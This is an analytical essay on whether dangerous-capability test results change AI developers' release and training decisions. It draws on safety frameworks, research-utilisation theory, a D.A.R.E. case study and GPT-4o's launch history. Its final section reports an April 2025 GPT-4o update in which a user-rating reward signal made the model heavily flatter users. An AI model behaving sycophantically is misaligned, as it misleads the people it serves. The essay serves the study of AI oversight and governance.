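# Why dangerous-capability findings may fail to change AI developers' decisions

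## How test results are meant to reach a decision, and three ways they can be used

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as guiding a beginner through making a biological weapon, or finding and exploiting unreported software flaws. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests themselves, sometimes with outside help, and say the results guide what they release and what they train. Many have also published a safety framework, a policy that links test results to the protections a model must have. The first appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025. METR is a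 third-party evaluator, a non-profit that tests models and reviews developers' risk assessments.

It is harder to tell whether the results affect the decisions. A company can test carefully, publish the scores and still release the model on the day it had planned. The tests may have found nothing worrying, executives may have judged that the benefits outweighed the risks they found, or the company may never have considered changing the date. Scholars of government have studied the same problem since the 1970s, when they noticed that little of the research agencies paid for seemed to change what the agencies did. Much of their vocabulary also applies to AI companies.

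### What a test measures

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, describes how the company tests whether a model makes it easier to make a biological weapon. Testers examine the help the model gives at five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Experts in the field design the tests, which cover topics such as troubleshooting a laboratory process. OpenAI also checks whether the model can act as well as advise, for instance by ordering precursor materials online.

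The testers want to know what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so they test a variant that almost never refuses instead of the version customers see. They run it at its strongest settings with the best supporting software they have. OpenAI still treats the score as a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may later find a better way to use it.

A model that succeeds on a capability test has the ability being tested, but one that fails may have it too, because the testers may have missed it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cybersecurity test on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when it could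 try several times.

Companies also test behaviour, meaning what a model tends to do, such as deceive, flatter or exceed its instructions. A model may be able to do something without being inclined to, or the reverse. OpenAI's framework bases all the thresholds for its main risk areas on capability. The company considers evidence about behaviour later, when it judges whether its protections against a misbehaving model are good enough, so this evidence affects decisions less directly.

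### From a score to a decision

OpenAI's framework describes in unusual detail how test results are meant to lead to a decision. The current version dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but still used it to rate a new model in *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 post.

OpenAI starts with automated tests. It decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the framework requires a stated response. Staff compile the results into a document for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments, which compares the evidence with the threshold. Each risk area has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond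 what they could have done with the tools of 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process of making one without a human when connected to the right equipment.

The comparison takes judgement. The committee considers how sound the tests were, and it can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as a laboratory study or an outside assessment, before it decides. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, leaves even more to judgement. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes thresholds mostly in words, and the company admits there that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed one. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in the policy's public change log that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had passed one threshold,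 for the ability to do AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Once a model crosses a threshold, the company must put safeguards in place, meaning measures that lower the risk from the model. OpenAI, for example, has to argue that the model refuses dangerous requests and resists attempts to trick it, that monitoring would catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy customers will have access. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. A second document sets out how harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other terms. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still addressing the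 danger.

The committee's recommendations are not binding. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The same executives appoint the committee's members for a year at a time and can decide without the committee, which has no power to "filibuster" under OpenAI's framework. A board committee can reverse the executives' decisions.

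Anthropic's arrangement looks similar near the top. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about release or development. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the board. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the risk anyway.

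So a worrying result can go through every step correctly, and the chief executive can still reject the advice without breaking a rule. The formal process also gives little indication of the standing of the people who carry it out. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

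### Release decisions and scaling decisions

Test results can inform two kinds of decision. In a release decision, a company decides whether, when, to whom and with what protections to make a model available. In a scaling decision, it decides whether to start, continue or pause training a more capable one.

Anthropic's pause in late 2026 is an example of a release decision. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the delay would last six weeks, with a possible extension in January. OpenAI had made a scaling decision that summer. It announced in *Pacing model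 development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold.

Safety frameworks treat release and further development differently. A model at OpenAI's High threshold needs safeguards against misuse before release, but the company can keep training it under tighter security. OpenAI says it will halt further development only at the Critical threshold, until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. METR found that nine of the twelve policies had conditions for halting release and eight had conditions for halting development. Six companies had both. Amazon, the Korean company Naver and Elon Musk's xAI had conditions only for release, while the chip maker NVIDIA and the start-up Magic had conditions only for development.

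A model's release is public and usually comes with a system card, the document in which the developer reports the model's test results and safeguards. But a training run can start or stop without anyone outside the company knowing, so the public learns about scaling decisions mostly from what companies choose to announce. Yet some of the danger arises before release. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a test at the end of training comes too late if the risk lies in the training itself or in the company's own use of the model.

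OpenAI has been moving towards checks at those earlier points. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any advanced run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for doing them well, is allowed to continue. Two months later, its *Managing frontier AI risk* dealt separately with research, internal use and release to customers. With such checks, there would be a definite point at which a finding about a model in training could affect a decision. Until now, usually only findings about finished models have had one.

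### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

The vocabulary for what happens to a finding comes largely from Carol Weiss, an American sociologist who spent years studying how officials in Washington treated research. In a 1977 paper, *Research for Policy's Sake*, she argued that officials seldom act directly on a study, and that research more often slowly changes how they see a problem. In 1979 she distinguished seven meanings of "using" research, which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarizes. Later writers condensed these into fewer categories, three of which matter most here.

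Most people think of instrumental use, in which a finding changes a specific decision. For example, a company postpones a launch because a test shows that its model has crossed a threshold. Weiss thought this was rare. She wrote that a commissioned study can settle a decision only if several conditions hold at once. There must be a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and an issue that depends at least partly on information. Someone has to know which information is missing. The research then has to supply it clearly, on time, and in a usable form, without conflicting with strong political interests.

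A dangerous-capability evaluation looks like a favourable case when judged against that list. The decision is definite, the chief executive has authority over it, and the framework states in advance what the company needs to know. The last few conditions are likely to be the problem, because the results are often far from clear, they may arrive days before a launch, and the competing interest is the company's own product.

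In some settings, findings determine decisions almost mechanically. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012), a review by an American scientific advisory body, gives the example of the census, whose results determine how many seats each state has in Congress because the law fixes the formula beforehand. With a safety framework, a company tries to do something similar by writing down its response before it sees the test results. How close it gets depends on how much discretion the company keeps, and both OpenAI and Anthropic keep a good deal.

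In conceptual use, a finding changes how people understand a problem without settling any specific decision. Suppose a hacking test persuades a company's engineers that a model might break out of the computers on which they train it. The company doesn't change any launch date, but the engineers think differently about every later experiment. Weiss believed that most social research influenced people in this way. Ideas that gradually spread through an organization can be oversimplified or wrong, however, and she remarked that the process might bring "endarkenment" as easily as enlightenment.

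Symbolic use means using a finding, or the mere fact of having tested, to justify a position reached on other grounds. The British political scientist Christina Boswell, who studied how European authorities used research on immigration, described two kinds in *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009). In the first, an organization gains authority by visibly having experts and studies, and the content of the studies hardly matters. In the second, people use knowledge to support a particular position they have already taken, so the content matters a great deal because only findings that support the position are useful.

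Both have counterparts in Weiss's 1979 paper. She described agencies that allied themselves with well-known researchers for the prestige, and debates in which people whose positions were already fixed used research as ammunition. An AI company does the first when it advertises the number of tests it ran or the reputation of an outside evaluator, and the second when it picks out a reassuring score to defend a launch it had already decided on.

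Calling a use of evidence "symbolic" need not imply bad faith. The National Research Council notes that when policymakers argue from evidence, their opponents find that evidence harder to ignore or leave unchallenged. A company that cites its tests in public likewise gives critics something to check and makes it awkward to stop testing later.

Imposed use occurs when an organization acts on findings because an outside body with power over it, such as a regulator, requires it to.

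These categories can overlap. A single result can delay a launch, change how engineers think and appear in a press release. The National Research Council says such typologies are useful for thinking but hard to apply, partly because the people involved often cannot say which kind of use they made of a finding.

### Would anyone have acted differently?

In 1981, Laura Leviton and Edward Hughes reviewed the research on how officials use evaluations and proposed a stricter test. A finding counts as used only if people would have thought or acted differently without it. Mentioning a study or reading it carefully is not enough. The William T. Grant Foundation, which funds research on young people, likewise asks whether evidence changes what would otherwise have happened in American school districts.

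This fits instrumental and conceptual use well. It also shows how symbolic use differs, in that the company would have made the same decision anyway and the finding affects, at most, how other people receive that decision.

The test is harder to apply to a company from outside, since nobody can rerun the launch without the finding. Outsiders usually compare what an organization planned before a result with what it did afterwards, but the plans are mostly private. OpenAI commits to publishing its reasoning for decisions on major releases, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. Its employees, but not the public, are entitled to ask for a summary of what the Safety Advisory Group recommended. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the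 Governance of AI (GovAI), counts these reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rest largely on self-reporting. A company that writes up its own decision has an incentive to present the evidence as the cause of it.

The timing of safeguards can also hide a test's influence. Under its framework, OpenAI starts work on safeguards as soon as a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding that it has. This is sensible, since good safeguards take time to build, but the protections may already be in place when the finding arrives, so the finding appears to change nothing. The test was probably still useful, because the company built the safeguards in expectation of a bad result, and nobody would have had that expectation without the tests and the threshold. Someone who looked only at the days just before and after the result would miss this.

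In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce work on site at the company to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. These assessors might learn what the company intended before a result came in. For most of the period from 2024 onwards, outsiders have only published documents, announced dates and what employees told reporters.

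### When a finding changes nothing

A test finding may fail to change a decision for at least five reasons. It may have supported what the company already planned to do. Executives may have considered it but given other factors more weight. It may have come too late, or they may have ignored it. Or the company may have changed its rule in response, so that the finding no longer called for the decision it once would have.

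A finding that confirms the plan is not a problem. Most tests of most models should confirm it, just as most bridge inspections end with the bridge still open. But a different result should be able to change the decision, and one launch that went ahead on schedule cannot show whether it would have.

A developer can also legitimately weigh a finding and decide against acting on it. Test results are one input among several, and both OpenAI and Anthropic allow executives to accept some risk. The finding itself may be poor evidence. A model that does well on written questions about laboratory work may not help a beginner succeed at the bench, and Barnett and Thiergart caution that performance on test tasks may carry over badly to real ones. An executive could therefore be right to give such a result little weight.

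However, a test that is too weak to justify a delay can't justify reassurance either. Low scores deserve more suspicion than high ones, given what happened with GPT-4 Turbo. A company that dismisses a bad result as unreliable but cites a good result from the same test is using the test to support a position it already holds.

A finding comes too late when the company has already made the decision it was meant to inform. The company may have announced a release date, signed contracts, or been using the model internally for weeks. In these cases, the problem is the schedule more than anyone's attitude to the evidence.

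A finding is ignored when nobody with authority seriously considers it. Outsiders can't distinguish an ignored finding from one that executives weighed and rejected unless someone recorded the reasons. Organizations can also go a long time without acting on unwelcome findings, as American schools did with those on the drug education programme D.A.R.E.

A change of rule is the hardest of the five to judge. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its own policy. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said that the delay had allowed better testing and that a short deadline encouraged rushed work. This is plausible, but the company still relaxed a limit after missing it. Rules written before anyone has much experience will need correcting, so the revision alone proves little. It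 is more revealing whether the company gave its reasons before it knew the result, and whether the new rule is stricter or looser than the old one.

OpenAI's framework already allows for one such change. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first find that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and it must publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

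Unlike all five, a binding finding leads a developer to do something costly that it would not otherwise have done. The cost matters because it is hard to fake. A postponed launch loses revenue, and a paused training run leaves expensive computers idle. Comparing cases could show which organizational conditions produce binding findings.

The same four questions apply to each of them. What did the testers find, and how reliable was the test? Which decisions were still open when the result arrived? What changed afterwards in the launch, the safeguards, the training or the rule itself? And what would have happened without the result? The last answer is always an inference, and it is most reliable when the company had publicly committed to a plan before the result came in.

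## A drug education programme that outlived its evaluations

Drug Abuse Resistance Education, or D.A.R.E., began in Los Angeles in 1983 as a joint project of the city's police department and its schools. Once a week for 17 weeks, a uniformed police officer taught a class of ten- to twelve-year-olds about drugs and how to refuse them. Parents, police chiefs and politicians liked the programme. Congress earmarked money for it, and the earmark had grown to $10 million by 1992, according to Youth Today's *A DAREing Rescue* (2001). *Past and Future Directions of the D.A.R.E. Program* (Ringwalt, Greene and colleagues, 1994), a study for the Justice Department, found that just over half of the country's school districts used D.A.R.E. in at least one school. Of the staff who ran drug education in those districts, 63% called its effects on pupils very satisfactory, while only 23% of the staff asked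 about other programmes said the same of those.

### What the evaluations found

Some of the same researchers also pooled the existing evaluations of D.A.R.E. in *A Meta-Analysis of Project DARE Outcome Evaluations* (Ennett, Tobler and colleagues, 1994). They found 18 studies and used the eight that met their standards of rigour. Each of the eight compared D.A.R.E. pupils with a control group just after the course ended. The researchers converted the results to effect sizes, which put outcomes measured on different scales into a common unit, usually the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of the scores. They treated effect sizes below 0.15 as small and those above 0.30 as strong.

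For drug use, the average effect was 0.06, with a range of 0.00 to 0.11 across the eight studies. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.06 means that the average D.A.R.E. pupil did better than about 52% of the control group, compared with 50% if the course had no effect. In the full report for the Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs, the researchers also compared D.A.R.E. with other courses for the same age group. Some of these used traditional teaching, and others were interactive, with pupils practising social skills with each other.

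| Average effect size | D.A.R.E. | Traditional courses | Interactive courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about drugs | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Social skills | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Attitudes to drugs | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Drug use | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

So D.A.R.E. taught children a good deal about drugs but hardly changed whether they used them. The researchers cautioned that few children of that age use drugs, which leaves little for any course to reduce, and that many pupils in the control groups probably had other drug lessons. They also noted that the rival courses were mostly small research projects, which may have been supervised more closely than a national programme can be.

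Later studies followed the pupils into their teens and beyond, when more of them had the chance to use drugs. *Youth Illicit Drug Use Prevention* (Kanof, 2003), a review for Congress's audit office, covered six long-term evaluations from Colorado, Illinois and Kentucky, with follow-ups of two to ten years. None found a significant difference in illicit drug use. Two found better attitudes to drugs about a year after the course, but the improvement faded. The Illinois study, led by the criminologist Dennis Rosenbaum, found drug use three to five percentage points higher among suburban pupils who had taken D.A.R.E. *A Multivariate Approach to a Meta-Analytic Review of the Effectiveness* (Pan and Bai, 2009) pooled 20 studies and found an effect on drug use of 0.05, almost exactly the 1994 figure.

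Schools kept the programme anyway. Kanof reported that it operated in about 80% of districts in 2002, and Pan and Bai put the share at more than 75% in 2007. Both figures came from D.A.R.E. or its partners, and they may not reflect cutbacks within districts. But schools could still get the original curriculum until 2009, fifteen years after the meta-analysis, according to CrimeSolutions, a Justice Department database that rates it ineffective.

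D.A.R.E. America, the non-profit that runs the programme, spent much of the 1990s attacking the research. Berman and Fox (2009), in *The Complicated Relationship between Research and Practice*, quote Rosenbaum's charge that it sued critics or threatened to sue them. Then a congressional subcommittee told the organization to revise its curriculum, and a foundation committed $14 million to a new one. In 2001 D.A.R.E.'s head, Glenn Levant, told the *New York Times*, "I'm not saying it was effective, but it was state of the art". By then the evaluations had led to changes in the programme, but most of its customers had kept using it.

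### Why some districts kept it and others dropped it

Carol Weiss at first assumed that schools kept D.A.R.E. because nobody was paying attention to the evaluations. She tested this with Erin Murphy-Graham and Sarah Birkeland in *An Alternate Route to Policy Influence* (2005). According to Berman and Fox, the team chose 16 school districts, four each in Colorado, Illinois, Kentucky and Massachusetts. All four states had already had large evaluations of D.A.R.E., so local officials had probably heard the results. Half of the districts were using the programme when the study began in 2001. The team interviewed the people who decided which drug prevention course to run.

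Weiss's assumption was wrong. Few of the officials had read the academic papers, but nearly all had seen or read something about the findings, and some had kept newspaper clippings. This is less surprising given the choice of states, and officials elsewhere may have known less. Still, these 16 districts had broadly the same information and responded to it differently.

Six had dropped D.A.R.E. in the few years before the study, and the negative findings played a part each time. In an Illinois district, the health coordinator's husband saved her a critical magazine article, and the district ended the programme. In a Kentucky town, the city manager and a police lieutenant already believed that D.A.R.E. didn't work, and newspaper stories about the research confirmed their view. In a Massachusetts town, a persistent local critic used the evaluations to persuade the governing board to end the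 programme over the school superintendent's objections. The critic's use of the evaluations would normally count as symbolic, but findings that one person cites for show or advantage can still change someone else's decision, and the town might well have kept D.A.R.E. without the research.

The districts that kept D.A.R.E. had reasons too. Several officials had never expected weekly lessons at age eleven to determine what teenagers did years later, and a school board member in Massachusetts called that expectation "silly". They valued that children got to know a police officer and that schools and police had begun to work together. Others thought their own D.A.R.E. programme was better than the ones in the studies. Lobbying by D.A.R.E. officials also helped keep the programme in some places. Weiss described the mixture as "rationality and rationalization". A companion paper, *Good reasons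 for ignoring good evaluation* (Birkeland, Murphy-Graham and Weiss, 2005), concluded that officials had weighed the pros and cons.

Rosenbaum (2007) disagreed. He argued that D.A.R.E. should be judged on drug prevention, the purpose for which it had been marketed to schools, and recommended ending it or cutting it back sharply in favour of courses that had passed rigorous evaluations. He has a point, since supporters can defend almost any programme after a bad result if they may choose a new purpose for it. But the districts' preferred purpose had gone largely untested. Ringwalt and colleagues noted in 1994 that none of the studies they reviewed had examined the relationships between officers and pupils, so superintendents couldn't learn from the evaluations whether that benefit was real.

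People also took a long time to absorb the findings. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*, the notes of a lecture by Weiss, records that many of the districts were cutting back or ending D.A.R.E. about eight years after the first evaluation results. She attributed this partly to a gradual change in how people thought about the programme, which is conceptual use, and partly to teenage drug use no longer looking like a crisis.

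### Findings with money attached

Districts also had a financial reason to drop D.A.R.E. that had little to do with anyone's opinion of it. From July 1998, a rule quoted by Rosenbaum required districts that wanted federal drug prevention money to choose programmes that had "demonstrated that they can be effective". The Department of Education left D.A.R.E. off its list of effective and promising programmes, and Congress later wrote the requirement for scientific evidence into law. The law did not ban D.A.R.E., but Berman and Fox report that many local officials read it as a ban. According to the magazine Reason, schools that used unlisted programmes risked losing their share of a $635 million budget.

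Weiss and her co-authors called this imposed use and added it to the three older categories. A district that gave up D.A.R.E. to protect its funding had in a sense acted on the evaluations, since they were why the programme was missing from the list. But its officials did not need to read or believe the evaluations, and could drop D.A.R.E. while still thinking it was excellent. The National Research Council suggests that imposed use may be a variant of instrumental use, and the visible result is the same. With imposed use, however, whoever writes the rule has to be convinced, rather than the person making the decision.

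Much then depends on the rule-writer's judgement. In *The Fairy Godmother—and Her Warts*, Weiss, Murphy-Graham and colleagues (2008) compared the federal government to a fairy godmother who grants evaluators their wish to be listened to at last. They counted the reduced support for D.A.R.E. as a success. However, the evidence for some of the programmes on the list was limited or questionable, and the selection process appeared biased. The rule also discounted what local teachers knew and did little to fit programmes to local conditions. Weiss and colleagues still thought it worthwhile to give evaluation more force.

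How programmes got onto such lists helps explain the worry. Kanof found that expert panels mostly judged material submitted by the programmes' developers or others, so a programme that nobody put forward could be missing however good it was. By D.A.R.E.'s own account, its director later searched a federal registry of evidence-based programmes for a curriculum to adopt and found nine candidates. D.A.R.E. chose *keepin' it REAL*. CrimeSolutions has since reviewed three studies of that curriculum and rated the evidence from all three inconclusive.

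The evidence for the elementary school version is not strong either. In *D.A.R.E./keepin’ it REAL elementary curriculum*, Hansen, Beamon and colleagues (2023) found less alcohol use and vaping than they expected without the course. But they compared the pupils with statistically simulated children, and only 24% of the pupils completed usable surveys a year after the start. D.A.R.E.'s current courses reach about 1.2 million American pupils a year. The federal lists pushed D.A.R.E. towards a different curriculum but did not establish that the new one worked.

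### How common each kind of use is

One programme in 16 districts can't show how often any of this happens. Amara, Ouimet and Landry surveyed 833 government officials for *New Evidence on Instrumental, Conceptual, and Symbolic Utilization of University Research* (2004). They found that the three older kinds of use (instrumental, conceptual and symbolic) all played a significant part in agencies' work at the same time. The amount of use varied greatly between policy areas. A few factors predicted use, but they affected each kind differently, so a change that encourages one kind may do little for another.

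Surveys like this depend on officials knowing and reporting what influenced them. Davies and Nutley (2008), in *Learning More About How Research-Based Knowledge Gets Used*, criticize the field for relying on such surveys too readily. They point out that research can become part of an organization's procedures and tools, so people use it without realizing it.

A later project studied documents instead of self-reports. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Conceptual Use of Research Evidence May Be More Common Than You Think* reports that researchers found 6,684 uses of research in 786 congressional bills, hearings and debates on childhood obesity from 2000 to 2014. They classed 68% as conceptual, 13% as instrumental and 12% as tactical, or used to justify a position already held. This fits Weiss's view that findings seldom settle decisions directly.

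The 68% figure for conceptual use needs some care, though, because the researchers inferred conceptual use when a speaker presented the evidence before the conclusion, and suspected tactical use when the order was reversed. A politician who has already decided can easily start with the evidence. Nearly three quarters of the conceptual uses, or about half of all uses in the study, were also attempts to persuade other policymakers. Weiss, who had also studied Congress, told her MIT audience that politicians most commonly used research to support an existing position. She and the researchers may be describing much the same behaviour under different names. The low figure for instrumental use looks more reliable, at least for Congress, though people use speeches and hearings to argue, and some instrumental use probably happens out of public view.

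Measured by spending, imposed use was even rarer in American government. The National Research Council estimated that evidence-based programmes made up less than 0.2% of non-military discretionary spending in 2011.

### From school districts to AI developers

These percentages describe legislators and officials who use other people's research, often on questions with no fixed decision point. The percentages should therefore not be applied to AI companies, where instrumental use could well be more common in release decisions.

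The two cases also differ in who does the work. Outside researchers evaluated D.A.R.E., its parent organization disputed the results, and school districts decided whether to keep it. An AI developer usually runs the tests, interprets them and makes the decision itself, and it can do all three within weeks. This avoids the delay of decision-makers learning about findings from newspapers. But the D.A.R.E. districts also knew about the findings, and that was not enough to make them act.

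Berman and Fox count more than 30 evaluations of D.A.R.E., by researchers whom the organization could criticize but could not stop. Nobody can build up a record like that for an AI model between the end of training and its launch, and outsiders need the company's permission to test it before release. An executive who doubts a single worrying result may therefore have better grounds than a school superintendent had in 2001, but also has more to gain from doubting it.

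Slow conceptual use also helps less. If a finding takes eight years to change people's minds, the model it concerned will be long out of date. The finding can still matter if the company applies it to later models, for example by adding a test or a safeguard to its standard procedure. Staff may then follow the procedure without knowing which result led to it, as in Davies and Nutley's point about embedded research.

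The districts' reasons for keeping D.A.R.E. apply more easily to AI developers. A company can argue that a model's benefits outweigh a bad test result, or that its safeguards are better than average, and either claim may be true. But Rosenbaum's objection applies to a developer that has published a safety framework and gives its tests a different purpose after seeing the result.

A regulator could require AI developers by law to act on evaluation findings, much as the Department of Education did through funding. The fairy godmother's problem would be worse here, because the companies themselves design many of the tests and write the thresholds. Making the results binding would also give a company a reason to choose tests its models were likely to pass.

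## GPT-4o: a fixed launch date in 2024 and overruled testers in 2025

In May 2024, OpenAI's safety staff had about a week to evaluate GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, before its launch. This was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Eleven months later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Staff had raised concerns before both releases, but OpenAI went ahead.

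### About a week to test the model

Under the version of the framework then in force, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to operate autonomously. It could release a model only if every rating was medium or lower once safeguards were in place.

In July 2024, three people told The Washington Post, in a story reprinted by the Sun Journal, that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date for GPT-4o and that some of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet it. The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. Testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees, and one of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

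A representative of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests but that the timing was "squeezed". The team had held dry runs in the weeks before, spent hundreds of thousands of dollars lining up human evaluators in several cities, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners. She said it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future.

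The Wall Street Journal followed in September with a longer account of turmoil at the company, including complaints of rushed launches and inadequate safety testing, according to Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*. Days later, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, confirmed parts of the Journal's timeline with their own sources. One source said teams had nine days for the safety assessments and worked at least 20 hours a day. Safety staff pleaded for more time with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Murati had sometimes delayed earlier launches at safety teams' request, over the commercial side's objections, but this time she said the date could not change. OpenAI had scheduled its event for 13 May to draw attention away from Google's developer conference on 14 May. OpenAI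 disputes this and says that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

The week and the nine days may refer to different pieces of work. Neither covered all the testing, because outside testers had been trying early versions since March. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company ran evaluations throughout development and a final sweep before launch. The rushed week was probably that final sweep, which mattered most because it tested the version closest to the one customers would get.

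### A disputed result after the launch

One source told Kahn and colleagues that at launch the safety team had not finished or verified all its tests, though its preliminary view was that the model was safe to release. Later, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, a model's ability to change people's views or get them to do something. The researcher told colleagues that the right rating might be "high". If so, OpenAI's own rule prohibited the release.

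OpenAI replied that the tests behind the higher rating had a methodological flaw and that "medium" was correct. It added that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely.

OpenAI published the system card about three months after the launch. It explains how the company reached the "medium" rating. Participants read articles written by GPT-4o or chatted with it about political topics, and OpenAI compared the change in their opinions with the effect of articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was no more persuasive than the writers overall, but it beat them in three of twelve comparisons. Under thresholds that OpenAI had fixed beforehand, this put the text version just over the line between low and medium. The model rated low in the other three areas. It solved 19% of high-school-level hacking challenges and almost none of the harder ones, and it failed all 100 attempts at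 a full test of copying itself and acquiring resources.

A "high" rating would therefore have been a whole level above a score that barely reached medium. A gap that wide could easily come from a faulty test, as OpenAI says, or from something the earlier test missed. Outsiders can't tell which without details of the later tests. It would also help to know whether OpenAI examined the favourable result as critically as the unfavourable one. The appeal to safe use is the weakest part of OpenAI's reply, because someone a chatbot has persuaded of a falsehood is unlikely to notice it, let alone report it.

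### Could any result have moved the date?

The best evidence on this comes from OpenAI's preparedness representative, who told the Post that he had foreseen the time problem and had spoken to Murati and other leaders in April. They agreed on a "fallback plan" in which, if a result was alarming, OpenAI would still go ahead with the launch but use an older version of GPT-4o that had already gone through the team's tests.

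So a bad result could have had a narrow instrumental use, by changing the model but not the launch date. That makes the launch party look less damning, since there would have been something to launch either way. The plan also deserves some credit because leaders committed to it before they knew the results.

But the plan depended on the testers finding the problem within the week. Having so little time made them more likely to miss something, and some evidence takes longer than a week to collect. For example, when OpenAI tested how persuasive GPT-4o's voice was, it surveyed participants again a week after they had heard the model. A study like that could not have fitted into the schedule for the May launch.

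Falling back on an earlier version also helps only if the danger is new to the later one. If a better test reveals an ability that older tests missed, the earlier version may well have it too, even though it passed those tests. The later persuasion result, if sound, may have been such a finding.

There is no sign that any test result would have moved the launch date. Murati's refusal to give the safety team more time doesn't prove that none would have, because the team had no alarming result to show her. She might have answered differently if the model had scored "high" on biological weapons. Still, the leaders had planned the launch so that an alarming result would not require a delay, and the sources say they had a strong commercial reason to keep to 13 May. Probably only a serious problem in both versions would have forced them to reconsider.

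The results supported the launch. Employees had expected the model to pass, and its low scores for hacking and autonomy suggest that they were right. OpenAI would probably have launched the same model on the same day without that week of tests. The tests also had some symbolic use. OpenAI and other developers had pledged at the White House in 2023 to test their models, and the spokesperson cited the tests as proof that the company had kept its promises. However, OpenAI would hardly have needed a fallback plan if it had only wanted to be seen testing.

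The representative said the team concluded afterwards, "Let's not do it again". It is doubtful that the company managed this. Kahn and colleagues report that four months later some staff felt the next major model, o1, was not safe enough to release, and that chief executive Sam Altman pushed to launch it anyway. Two members of the board's safety committee responded that the company had tested o1 rigorously. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes.

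That same month, OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks its framework covers, and some critics singled out the change (Fortune, 2025). The disputed GPT-4o result may not have been the reason. But if a researcher got the same result for a new model today, the framework would have no persuasion threshold for it to cross.

### The update that flattered users

The problem with the April 2025 update was in GPT-4o's behaviour, and nobody suggested that the model had gained a dangerous ability. The case is relevant here because OpenAI documented, in more detail than companies usually do, how it gave other measures more weight than a warning from its own testers.

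The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy here means a tendency to please the user through flattery or by endorsing whatever they think or feel. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its launch. Each involved further reinforcement learning, with several "reward signals" to score the model's answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

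The new version then went through the usual review. Offline evaluations, which use stored questions instead of live users, covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and some sensitive topics such as suicide. OpenAI had some tests for deception and made-up facts, but used them more to track progress than to block a release. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guide to model behavior, already discouraged it.

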